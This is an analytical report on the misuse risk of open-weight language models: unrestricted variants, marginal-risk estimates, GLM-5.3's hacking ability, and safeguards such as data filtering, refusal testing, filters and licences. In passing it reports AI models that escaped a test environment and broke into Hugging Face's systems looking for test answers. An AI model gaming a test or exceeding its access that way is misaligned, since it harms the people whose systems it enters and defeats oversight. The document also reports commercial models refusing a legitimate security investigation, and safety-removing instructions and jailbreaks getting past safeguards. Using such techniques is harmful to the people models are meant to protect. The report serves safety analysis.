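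A third kind of survey counts servers. *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, reports 293 days of scans by SentinelLABS, a security company's research team, and Censys, a company that maps the internet. They scanned for a popular program for running models on one's own machine. Normally nobody else can reach the program, but 175,108 machines in 130 countries had exposed it to the whole internet. The scans detected 36% of these machines only once. At least 201, or about one in 870, had a standard instruction telling the model to ignore its safety limits. The true number is probably higher because many machines didn't reveal their instructions.

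A spammer can use an exposed machine to write messages while its owner pays for the electricity. The researchers describe this danger and several others, but they report no crime committed through any of the machines. An entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws*, nevertheless treats the study as evidence of crime. Its AI-written summary says that hackers are exploiting thousands of models for scams and child sexual abuse material, and the entry classifies the harm as having already happened. Anyone who counts the incidents in the monitor will include this one.

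Proven harm is much rarer in the public record. The CopyCop news sites probably used an unrestricted model, and WormGPT's seller said it had roughly 200 customers. Michigan Public found mostly anecdotes, such as one about a person in a chat room for Islamic State supporters who claimed to have used an unrestricted model to research a bombing. The claim may have been a boast.

The surveys therefore found thousands of unrestricted versions, a few hundred applications with an apparently bad purpose and a handful of documented cases. They don't show how to estimate the number of victims from the number of unrestricted versions. The small number of documented cases isn't very reassuring, since researchers can't see private use. Police could learn more by recording whether each computer they seize from a fraudster holds a language model, and what the fraudster did with it. A few hundred such records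 would be more informative than another count of repositories.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Even a complete count of abuse wouldn't show how much of it a particular release had caused, because some abusers would simply have used another tool. The usual way to deal with this is to estimate the marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

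"Expected" means that each possible harm counts in proportion to its probability. Suppose that 100 people would like to misuse a new model, and 95 of them already have an equally good tool. The release gives a new ability to at most the other five. If two of those five would go through with the misuse, the release adds two abusers, even though all 100 people may use the new model. This is why Yannic Kilcher's demand for an example of a harm that only GPT-4chan could cause was partly reasonable.

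*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) did the most to make this the standard way to frame the dispute. Its 25 authors included academics and employees of organisations that publish open-weight models, such as Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. They reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and cyberattacks, and found that most studies had not clearly compared the models with tools people already had, such as web search.

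The US government adopted the same approach a few months later. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to President Biden from the Commerce Department's NTIA, concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions in the future. It recommended that the government keep monitoring open models, and in particular measure how long they take to catch up with closed ones.

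Both documents are about models much weaker than today's, so their conclusions about the size of the risk are out of date. Measurements are still scarce, however. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

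OpenAI made one of the more thorough attempts to estimate how much risk a release would add before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained private copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, assuming that a well-funded abuser would do the same. The copies generally did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, but scored about 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 on a set of external biology tests. OpenAI judged the added risk to be minimal and released gpt-oss.

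Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival open models the same extra training, so they may have overstated what gpt-oss added beyond them. Their comparison with o3 probably understates what gpt-oss added. They used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to represent what a determined abuser might get out of the ordinary one. The public can't use that version, and an abuser who had to work around o3's refusals would have had a worse tool. OpenAI was also judging a release that it wanted to make.

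### Why "at most five" can be too low

The example of the 100 would-be abusers assumes that someone who has a tool will use it. In practice, many people have access to things that they never get round to using. Suppose the existing tool takes a weekend to set up, and only one in five of the 95 bothers. The new model does the same job but takes ten minutes to set up, so two in five people now go ahead:

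| | People | Abusers without the release | Abusers with it | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No equally good tool | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Already have one | 95 | 19 | 38 | 19 |
| Total | 100 | 19 | 40 | 21 |

The release adds 21 abusers, and 19 of them already had an equally good tool.

Some evidence suggests that convenience matters this much. Garcia and colleagues found that the number of new applications built on unrestricted versions rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, at the same time as improvements to a program that makes models easy to install. The surge in new unrestricted versions came several months later, so it can't have started the faster growth. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention the installation program, while 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face.

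This is only a correlation. Models also became more capable during 2025, and AI coding assistants made it quicker to write any kind of application. A better test would compare this growth with the growth of similar applications built on ordinary models. If those applications also grew fivefold, easier installation might still be the cause, but it wouldn't have increased abuse any faster than other uses.

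When many people publish similar models, adding up the marginal risk of each release can also understate the harm they cause together. Suppose ten hobbyists release equally good models in the same week. Each can truthfully say that, without her model, abusers would have used one of the other nine, so the marginal risk of each release is zero. Yet together the ten releases gave a tool to the five people who would otherwise have had none.

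If each new model is slightly better than the last, each developer can compare its model with the previous one and find only a small difference. The next company to publish an open-weight model could use gpt-oss as its baseline, and the company after that could use the newer model. After thirty releases, open models might be far more dangerous than at the start, even though every developer had reported a negligible change. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model of two years earlier, would reveal the total change but not which developer should have stopped.

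The subtraction also gives a different result when the new model is clearly better than anything the 95 already have. All 100 people then gain from it. If someone else would soon have published an equally good model, the harm depends on how long the lead lasts:

added harm ≈ extra harm per month × months until an equally good open model appears anyway

The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight model of June 2026 was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking. It estimated a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. A company that keeps a strong model closed may therefore delay the spread of that model's abilities by only about half a year, though defenders can do a lot in that time.

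*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that other people can weaken a model's safety training by fine-tuning it after release, which a comparison made on the day of release would miss.

### Hugging Face's break-in and the case for open models

In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions with leading commercial AI models. The safeguards on those models blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. It helped them finish in hours work that would usually have taken days, and the log, which contained stolen passwords and keys, never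 left the company's systems.

This is a strong example in favor of open models, since the need was urgent and the commercial models had failed. But it doesn't show that defenders need unrestricted versions, because the ordinary GLM-5.2 was enough. A week earlier, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), had found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks. The leniency that makes the model attractive to attackers probably also made it useful to Hugging Face.

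Hugging Face says that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Their providers could approve trusted security teams in advance and relax the safeguards for them. That would work well for Hugging Face, but not for an unapproved volunteer who maintains a small piece of free software. When Z.ai announced the next version, GLM-5.3, in August, it likewise argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few companies shouldn't control them, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters.

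Open models have many legitimate uses besides keeping sensitive data private. Kapoor and colleagues note that researchers sometimes need a model without safety filters, for instance to simulate how people behave online, including the toxic remarks they make. Researchers also need to repeat experiments, which is impossible if the company has withdrawn the model. Michigan Public adds that police may use unrestricted versions to simulate terrorist attacks.

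The same report quotes the maker of a program that creates unrestricted versions of models, who thinks that a very small group of companies decides what models may say. He argues that if only powerful people had unrestricted models, they would keep their power forever. This argument is strongest for very capable models, since a weak one gives nobody much power, but critics also worry most about the release of very capable models.

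Defenders of open models should apply the same subtraction to the benefits. If 95 of 100 nurses already have an equally good tool for simplifying leaflets, a new one helps at most the other five, plus any who find it more convenient. A developer who counts every happy user as a benefit, but only the additional abusers as a harm, will nearly always decide to publish.

### GLM-5.3 and the case against

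Critics of open releases can cite Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3. In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking. It gave the model instead to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had similar abilities.

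*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. The difference between these rates, 12% and 14%, is small enough to be chance. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while GLM-5.2 had succeeded at none. A researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day. With less than an hour of the researcher's attention, it found several unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack.

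Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen report that the company also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. But in Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

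How much GLM-5.3 adds depends on the baseline. It adds little to what closed models can do, because Mythos Preview could already do as much. But criminals couldn't get Mythos Preview, and they would have met refusals and monitoring on the closed models available to them. Compared with the tools they could have used, GLM-5.3 may add a great deal.

The critics' best argument is probably that a release can't be reversed, because the company can't collect the copies again. A company that wrongly holds a model back can still publish it the next month, and loses only a month's benefits. When the size of the risk is very uncertain, that is a good reason to wait for more evidence, at least for models that might do severe damage.

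Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But Fasano and colleagues cite a CAISI assessment that also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber ability, so the main finding is hard to dismiss as commercially motivated. They concede that the same abilities can help defenders.

*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that on 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the model's weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models. It does count against the most alarming predictions, such as an immediate wave of disasters. But victims can take much longer than a month to discover a break-in, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

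The break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard it is to identify the model behind an attack. When the company published its account, it didn't know whether the intruder was running on a commercial model or an open one. OpenAI later disclosed, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), that the intruders were its own models, which had escaped from a test environment and were looking for the answers to the test. These models were closed, which counts against the assumption that keeping weights private keeps a model under control, and an open model helped to investigate the damage.

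### Where a hobbyist's small model falls

The arguments about GLM-5.3 apply to few small developers, because their models can't do what GLM-5.3 can. NTIA's definition excluded models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and 41% of the entries in the 10a Labs survey had between 3 and 8 billion. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the benefits of releasing a model's weights may outweigh the added risk when the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate.

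A hobbyist can still make a rough estimate. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists six steps proposed by Kapoor and colleagues, which fit the leaflet model quite well. The first is to specify the threat, here a counterfeiter who wants leaflets for fake tablets. The second and third are to ask how much of this already happens and what existing defences stop it, such as customs checks and pharmacists who know the real packaging. The fourth is to look for evidence of what the model adds, the fifth is to ask how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and the sixth is to write down the assumptions and doubts.

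The leaflet model adds very little here, because the counterfeiter can photocopy a genuine leaflet. He might use the model to write a leaflet for a medicine that doesn't exist, or to produce leaflets in a friendlier style, but any general chatbot could do the same. After an hour's work on these six questions, the hobbyist could probably publish with a fairly clear conscience about counterfeiters.

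An unrestricted version of a small model is harder to judge. Thousands already exist, so one more adds almost no new ability. But if it is unusually easy to install, it could still bring in people who wouldn't have bothered with the others, as in the table above. Repackagers could also bring in new users while adding almost no new ability. One account made 2,905 of the 8,164 copies, and its owner may have more influence on who uses unrestricted models than most of the people who made them.

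Kapoor and colleagues' framework covers only intentional misuse, which leaves out the parent who asks the leaflet model how much medicine to give her child. The subtraction works differently for her. Suppose 1,000 parents ask a large commercial model about doses, and it gives 20 of them (2%) a wrong answer. The hobbyist then publishes a small model that gets 10% wrong, and half of the parents switch to it because it is free and private. The large model now gives 10 wrong answers and the small one gives 50, so the release has added 40 wrong answers.

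If no other model had existed, those parents might have read the leaflet or asked a pharmacist, and the small model could have done even more harm. But a good alternative doesn't excuse the hobbyist here as it does with the counterfeiter. A parent who has a better source is worse off if she uses the hobbyist's model instead, while a counterfeiter who has a better tool won't use it at all.

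## Which protections can be built in before release?

Developers can make a model harder to misuse before they publish it, but some measures need far more resources than others. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a new model takes a cluster of graphics processors, while testing a finished model for misuse may take only a laptop and a weekend's work with an expert such as a pharmacist.

### Filtering the training data

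Safety training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the weights, so someone who alters the model may be able to recover it. Filtering dangerous material out of the training text is more thorough, because much less can be recovered from a model that never learned about the subject.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested training-data filtering on biology that could help with weapons as well as medicine. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some of the models, they first removed documents on the dangerous subjects. About 92% of documents passed a keyword check. Some versions of the filter then used a small language model to judge the rest, while others removed everything the keywords had caught.

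O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge by asking about related but harmless facts. On the harder form of the test, the filtered models did no better than random guessing, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The team then trained the models on the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best protections added after training. The researchers concede that this isn't a lot, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think getting good enough text would be the bigger obstacle.

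Harmless fine-tuning is the more useful case for small developers. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out of the models, but it quickly undid a protection that the researchers had added after the original training. A hobbyist who starts from a filtered model is therefore unlikely to bring the missing knowledge back by accident.

Filtering training data doesn't help when the request itself contains the dangerous information, as it might after a web search. Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on attitudes. When other teams removed toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a model needs precise facts to help with biology but not to be abusive.

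Filtering training data can give varying results even when a developer knows how to do it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that one attempt at filtering did not work on OpenAI's gpt-oss. It is also unclear whether larger models need stricter filtering, and how to filter well across many languages. A developer may discover a mistake only at the end of a long training run and have to start again.

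Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology because it overlaps with ordinary programming. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about three trillion weights. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had become steadily better at hacking during its later training, largely as a by-product of learning to program. Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of training but kept the general programming tasks. On the company's own test, based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, a version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%.

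This is a modest reduction. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. Without the cuts, the score would have risen by about 57 percentage points, so the cuts prevented a sixth of the rise. If success on one flaw is unrelated to success on another, someone who tries the released model on two flaws will fail at both less than 4% of the time.

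The timing of the cuts may have limited their effect. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with more training, so the cuts couldn't remove what K3 had already learned, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds the released model about as good as a closed model from June 2026 at attacking three simulated networks. That fits Moonshot's stated aim of staying behind the best closed models rather than making its own harmless. Moonshot deserves some credit for publishing a comparison of what the model could do with and without the safeguard, which developers rarely do.

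Filtering the text used less than 1% of the computing that O'Brien and colleagues needed for training, so it adds little to the total cost of making a model. It still occupied 80 powerful graphics processors for about a day and a half. At $2 an hour for each processor, that would cost about $5,760 before training began. Someone who only fine-tunes an existing model can't filter the text that another developer already used to train it.

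The leaflet hobbyist could look for a filtered starting model, but the ones O'Brien and colleagues published are research models that weren't trained to follow instructions, so they would probably write poor leaflets. She can also read her own data. At 30 seconds each, 3,000 leaflets would take her 25 hours, and she might find withdrawn medicines, outdated doses or a patient's name. Latitude either skipped this check on AI Dungeon's training stories or did it badly, and players found the unsafe ones. Filtering can't stop the counterfeiter, though, because the counterfeiter only wants good leaflets.

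### Keeping the original model's safety training

The hobbyist's starting model probably came with safety training, which she can weaken by accident. Fine-tuning on leaflets adjusts the weights to make good leaflets more likely. None of her examples involves refusing a request, so nothing in the process preserves the model's refusals.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when users do not intend it to. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found the same with Llama 2 and Mistral models of seven billion weights each. The researchers trained them on maths problems, on code, and on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Harmful requests succeeded more often afterwards, although the new data contained nothing harmful.

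Those two models are old, but developers still face the problem. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) suggests that most well-meaning developers are probably unaware of it. Earlier research reviewed in that paper found that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most damage, so a developer training on 3,000 medicine leaflets may be at particular risk. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) looked for lost safety in 14 small fine-tuned models published on Hugging Face. Some of their makers had removed the restrictions on purpose, so the sample can't show how often safety is lost by accident.

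The basic remedy is to give the model the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and compare how often it refuses. The comparison works only if nothing else changes, because even trivial differences in procedure can alter the result. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that conclusions about fine-tuning could depend on which test questions the researchers chose and what they used to judge the answers.

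The judge is often another language model, called a guard, which labels each answer safe or harmful. Fine-tuning changes the style of the answers, which may cause the guard to mislabel them. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) recommends having the guard label answers to harmless questions as well. If it starts labeling those answers harmful, at least part of the apparent loss of safety comes from labeling errors. The paper also recommends testing every language the model will serve, including those missing from the fine-tuning data. A native speaker should then read a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them.

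If the safety training has weakened, the developer can try mixing some of the original model's refusals into the fine-tuning data. *Lost in Refusal* suggests including five copies each of a few dozen refusals, so 40 refusals would add 200 examples. The paper's main fine-tuning took about 78 minutes for 1,800 examples on one Apple laptop, so another 200 should add roughly nine minutes.

Adding refusals can also make a model too cautious, so the developer needs to count refusals of harmless questions too. The hobbyist's results might look like this (the figures are invented):

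| | Original model | Fine-tuned on leaflets | Fine-tuned on leaflets and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, of 200 | 190 | 160 | 184 |
| Harmless questions refused, of 200 | 6 | 5 | 22 |
| Leaflets rewritten correctly, of 50 | 30 | 46 | 45 |

The added refusals restore 24 of the 30 refusals that the model had lost. But the model also refuses 22 harmless questions instead of 5, perhaps including one from a widow who wants to know how to dispose of her husband's morphine. Since the hobbyist built the model for patients, she might reasonably add fewer refusals and accept that it will be somewhat less strict.

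Researchers are also developing repairs for models that have already lost some of their safety training. *SafeTune* (2026) presents a software library for finding and repairing such losses, and *Safety Direction Adapter* describes a patch that needs no further training but isn't guaranteed to reverse them fully.

These protections mainly help people who use the model as published. Anyone who wants a model that refuses nothing can download one of the thousands of deliberately unrestricted versions instead.

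### Testing for misuse

A test for misuse can start with a list of the people who might use the model and what each would want from it. The hobbyist would first list patients, parents and clinics, then anyone who could profit from a convincing leaflet, such as the counterfeiter or a seller of miracle supplements.

She should then try what those people would try, concentrating on tasks the model isn't meant for, since she has probably tested the intended one. She could ask for a child's dose without supplying a leaflet, request a leaflet for a medicine that doesn't exist, or paste in a leaflet that omits the dose. If the model invents a dose, she can add training examples in which the correct output is a note that the dose is missing.

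Someone other than the developer should also try the model, preferably someone who knows the subject and has no stake in the release. A pharmacist may notice within minutes that a model leaves pregnancy warnings out of medicine leaflets. The hobbyist who built it could read fifty leaflets and miss the omission because they are all well written.

A small test can miss a serious fault. If the model gets the dose right in all 50 test leaflets, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, because a model that fails 6% of the time has roughly a one in twenty chance of passing 50 tests in a row. The general rule is:

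highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests without a failure

To show that the error rate is probably below 1%, the hobbyist would need about 300 correct leaflets in a row, all different and typical of what patients will paste in. Checking only the doses, at a minute per leaflet, would take five hours.

A developer who tests her model before release should record each request and answer, the model version and the settings, so that she can repeat the test whenever she changes something. Writing things down may also lead her to think further about ethics. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which filling out a model card had that effect on developers.

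Their paper on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse notes that deliberately generating such images is illegal in the United States, even for a safety test, so developers either test substitutes or avoid the subject. Laws on text differ between countries, so the maker of a role-play chatbot should find out what the law allows before testing for similar content.

Free software can run the more standard tests. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a model sets of questions and scores the answers. Another program, garak, scans a model for many known weaknesses. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records a garak test of whether an earlier Kimi model would reproduce excerpts from its training documents. The model passed six of nine attempts, which is consistent with a true pass rate from about 30% to 93%. A developer would need many more attempts to get a useful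 estimate. General tools are also unlikely to cover counterfeit leaflets, so the hobbyist's own list matters more for misuse specific to her model.

Anyone who publishes weights should also consider what the model could do if it refused nothing, because somebody may well make such a version. The leaflet model probably couldn't do much more than before.

The evidence for such informal tests is mostly indirect. Asking around would probably have helped Walton with AI Dungeon, but not Kilcher, who already knew the risk of GPT-4chan. A more direct study would take a few hundred similar models, have half the developers run a weekend's tests before release, and compare what happened afterwards.

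### Adding a separate filter

A developer can also add a filter without changing the model. The filter is a separate program, often a small language model, that checks each request before the main model receives it and each answer before the user sees it. One person can add a ready-made filter in a day or so. Meta published a free one, Llama Guard, in 2023.

Filters work best with hosted access, because users can't remove a filter that runs on the developer's server. The developer pays for extra computing on every request, and the filter may block harmless requests, as AI Dungeon's did.

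Developers can check both requests and answers, but the two checks usually make related mistakes, which limits how much the second one helps. If each check misses a fifth of harmful cases, only 4% will get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but more will when they tend to miss the same cases. For example, a counterfeiter's request for a leaflet and the leaflet itself can both look ordinary, so both checks will probably miss him.

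A developer can release filters alongside a model's open weights, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* calls such filters valuable to release but "trivial" for users to disable.

This also affects how developers should report their tests. Anzen Research, a little-known auditing group, tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own service, with a filter active, and from the published weights on another company's servers, with no filter. It treats the first result as a lower bound on how badly the model can behave. If the hobbyist tests her model behind a filter and then publishes the weights, the model will probably behave worse for people who download it than it did in her tests.

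A filter is still worth publishing with the weights, because many users don't want to remove it. A clinic that puts the leaflet model on its website would probably want a filter that catches questions about doses and refers parents to a pharmacist.

Protections inside the weights are harder to leave out, but enough further training can undo them in any model, so the realistic aim is to make removing them take a lot of training. According to O'Brien and colleagues, people could consistently undo earlier methods of making safeguards last within several hundred training steps. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists 16 unsolved problems, including how to train a model so that its safeguards survive later changes. A small developer shouldn't expect to solve this problem alone.

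### Why hobbyists rarely use these measures

Kale and colleagues count the hobbyist community among the most urgent unsolved problems in their field. They argue that safety efforts usually target companies, while hobbyists who build on companies' models may lack the resources, incentives or oversight to maintain the original safeguards. They also cite research suggesting that hobbyists program largely because they find it intellectually stimulating. Hobbyists may therefore skip tedious checks, such as repeating 200 old requests after every change to a model.

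Teaching hobbyists about the risks might help, but Kale and colleagues say researchers have barely studied this. People can become defensive when they learn about unintended harm from their models, and researchers who study these communities risk harassment. The paper is mainly about images and doesn't measure how many hobbyists use safeguards, so it is better evidence that these obstacles exist than of how often they stop hobbyists from using safeguards.

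Hobbyists can't afford to filter a training collection of 550 billion tokens, but they can use a laptop to test a model's refusals before and after fine-tuning. Many probably skip this test because they don't know that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. The programs they use for fine-tuning could run the test automatically and show the two scores side by side. Hobbyists would then learn about lost refusals even if they hadn't suspected a problem, and some might find it interesting to fix.

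## Do model cards, licences and controlled access restrain users?

A developer who has finished testing a model can still influence how people use it. She can tell them what it is for, forbid certain uses, or control who gets it. A warning or a standard licence takes under an hour to add, while controlling access can cost money every month.

### The model card as an instruction

A user can only follow a warning that says what to do. Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often consist of broad disclaimers, such as "may generate harmful content", and don't explain how anyone tested the model or when it failed. The leaflet hobbyist could easily write something just as vague:

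> This model may produce inaccurate output. Please use it responsibly.

A clinic can do nothing with this. A precise warning names the task, the known failure and the check that the user should make (the test result here is invented):

> Use this model only to simplify a medicine leaflet that you paste in. In our tests, the model left out the pregnancy warning in 4 of 50 leaflets. Before giving the result to a patient, compare every dose and warning with the original. Do not ask for a dose without pasting in a leaflet, because the model may invent one.

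A nurse could make that comparison in a few minutes. The last sentence is for parents, but a parent who uses the model through someone else's website will probably never see the card. The hobbyist could ask the people who build such websites to put that sentence beside the text box.

Chae and colleagues accept that compulsory notices, such as privacy policies, often fail to help consumers, but argue that people who read model cards have more technical knowledge. This argument applies well to the clinic's web developer but not to the parent.

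There is very little evidence on whether model cards change what anyone does. The closest thing to an experiment is in *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024). The team chose 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had almost no documentation, and one member, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a card of about 600 words for each, taking 40 minutes per card on average. The team then compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards with those of 92 similar models.

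Sixteen of the models received their model cards in the week of 14 November 2022, and their downloads rose by 29%, with a margin of error from about 11% to 48%. The other 26 had received theirs a week earlier, and their downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise for the comparison models.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden the effect on downloads of the 26 models. This isn't very convincing, because the three weeks after the later uploads also included Thanksgiving, and the comparison models were measured over the same holiday. The true effect may be anywhere from zero to fairly large.

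Download counts don't measure how carefully people use a model. A clear card could attract more users without making any of them more careful, and some of the new users might misuse the model. Chae and colleagues still list the effect of such documents on misuse as an open question. But a clinic that wants correct leaflets has a strong reason to follow a precise warning, and 40 minutes is a short time to spend on that.

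### Licences that forbid named uses

An ordinary open-source licence lets people use a work for any purpose. A behavioural-use licence also lets them run, change and share it, but only if they avoid certain uses and attach the same restrictions to any modified version. The best-known examples are the Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL.

In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) compared 77 clauses from seven licences and grouped them into 22 types. Almost all of the licences forbid discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Some also forbid military use, the creation of malicious software, or medical advice from an unaccredited system that no medical professional oversees.

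The counterfeiter would violate at least two of these clauses by breaking the law and spreading false information for profit. A website that used the leaflet model to answer parents' questions about doses might violate the medical clause, even if its owner only wanted to help.

RAIL licences covered 1% of the licensed models on Hugging Face in September 2022 and 24%, or 41,700 models, in January 2024. Much of this growth came from image generators, because many people built on Stable Diffusion, which used such a licence. A later count in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) found a share of 12.1%, or about 79,000 of nearly 650,000 licensed models. The number of RAIL-licensed models had almost doubled while their share had halved, though the two counts may have defined the licences slightly differently.

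Popular models show a different trend. Longpre and colleagues found that models with fully open licences were losing download share, mainly to models with acceptable-use policies. These policies list forbidden uses and may be part of a licence or separate from it. A few very popular families, such as Meta's Llama, probably explain much of the difference.

The 2024 study included interviews on why developers choose these licences, with four people who had used them for well-known projects in language, code, robotics and computer vision. They wanted to share their work openly but worried about how others would use it. Ordinary open-source licences didn't address this, and writing a new one was hard. One interviewee said that licensing was "not our expertise, and would have required resources that we didn't have". Another had avoided modifying an existing licence because users wouldn't know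 how the two versions differed.

Some of them wanted a tick-box form, and the researchers built one. It has 10 compulsory restrictions and 15 optional ones. People used it to make 308 licences in the 14 months after March 2024, and about half of them customised the restrictions.

The interviewees had worked in AI for 18 years on average, so they can't tell us much about hobbyists. Many hobbyists probably keep the licence of the model they started from. Some of the researchers had also helped invent these licences, so they may have been inclined to see a demand for them.

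Supporters of open-source software object to licences that forbid certain uses. They argue that people should be free to run software for any purpose, so a model with forbidden uses isn't open source. Some developers have changed their approach. Stable Diffusion moved from a behavioural-use licence to an open-source one and then back, while the Chinese company DeepSeek restricted the uses of its V3 model but not of the later R1.

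### What survives when people republish a model

A licence can require everyone to pass on its restrictions, but many people don't. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of models on Hugging Face, where one model in each pair was made from the other. The licence changed in 15% of the pairs, usually to a more permissive one.

The licence for Google's Gemma models forbids several uses, including sexual chatbots, and requires anyone who shares a modified version to include the licence. When people changed this licence, they most often replaced it with Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard open-source licences with no such restrictions.

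The other 85% of pairs kept the same licence, but many of the original models already had permissive licences, which nobody had much reason to change. Restrictive licences may well have changed more often than 15% of the time. Changing the label doesn't necessarily cancel the original conditions, but it does mean that an honest user two generations later may never learn about them.

Licence restrictions seem to disappear almost completely when developers build models into applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced links from popular models to about 136,000 software projects. Some of the models had licences written for machine learning, which often restrict use, but only 0.4% of the links from those models led to a project with a licence of that kind. By the team's own rules, 35.5% of all links had a licence conflict.

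The result depends heavily on those rules. Under two other sets of rules for comparing licences, only 1.1% and 3.2% of the same links conflicted. Jewitt and colleagues argue that the other rules miss the special conditions in AI licences, such as the duty to include the original terms. That is a fair point, but a project can have a permissive licence for its own code and download the model when it runs. The project's licence then doesn't release anyone from the model's terms.

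The researchers also found that developers could have fixed 86.4% of the conflicts by choosing a different licence for their project. This suggests that most developers were careless or confused rather than trying to escape the restrictions.

Users don't seem to discuss licences much. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on Hugging Face, recorded five about licensing, compared with 49 about fine-tuning and 61 about how to call a model from code. This is more likely because users want to get the model working and don't think about the terms than because the terms are clear.

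### Can an individual enforce a licence?

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, report that some companies had suspended accounts, but that no model's creator had sued for money or for a court order to stop a forbidden use. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues still described clauses restricting use as untested in court, and no case testing them appears to have become public since.

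Users do violate model licences. Henderson and Lemley point to people who used open image models to make sexual pictures of others without their consent, which the licences almost always forbid. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that made such pictures, but the models' creators did not sue them.

Henderson and Lemley think the legal basis for enforcing these licences is weak. A licence normally gives permission to use something the licensor owns, and model weights probably don't qualify for copyright. A developer could argue instead that the user had agreed to a contract, but a contract binds only the people who accepted it. If the counterfeiter got the leaflet model from a friend, he may never have accepted the terms.

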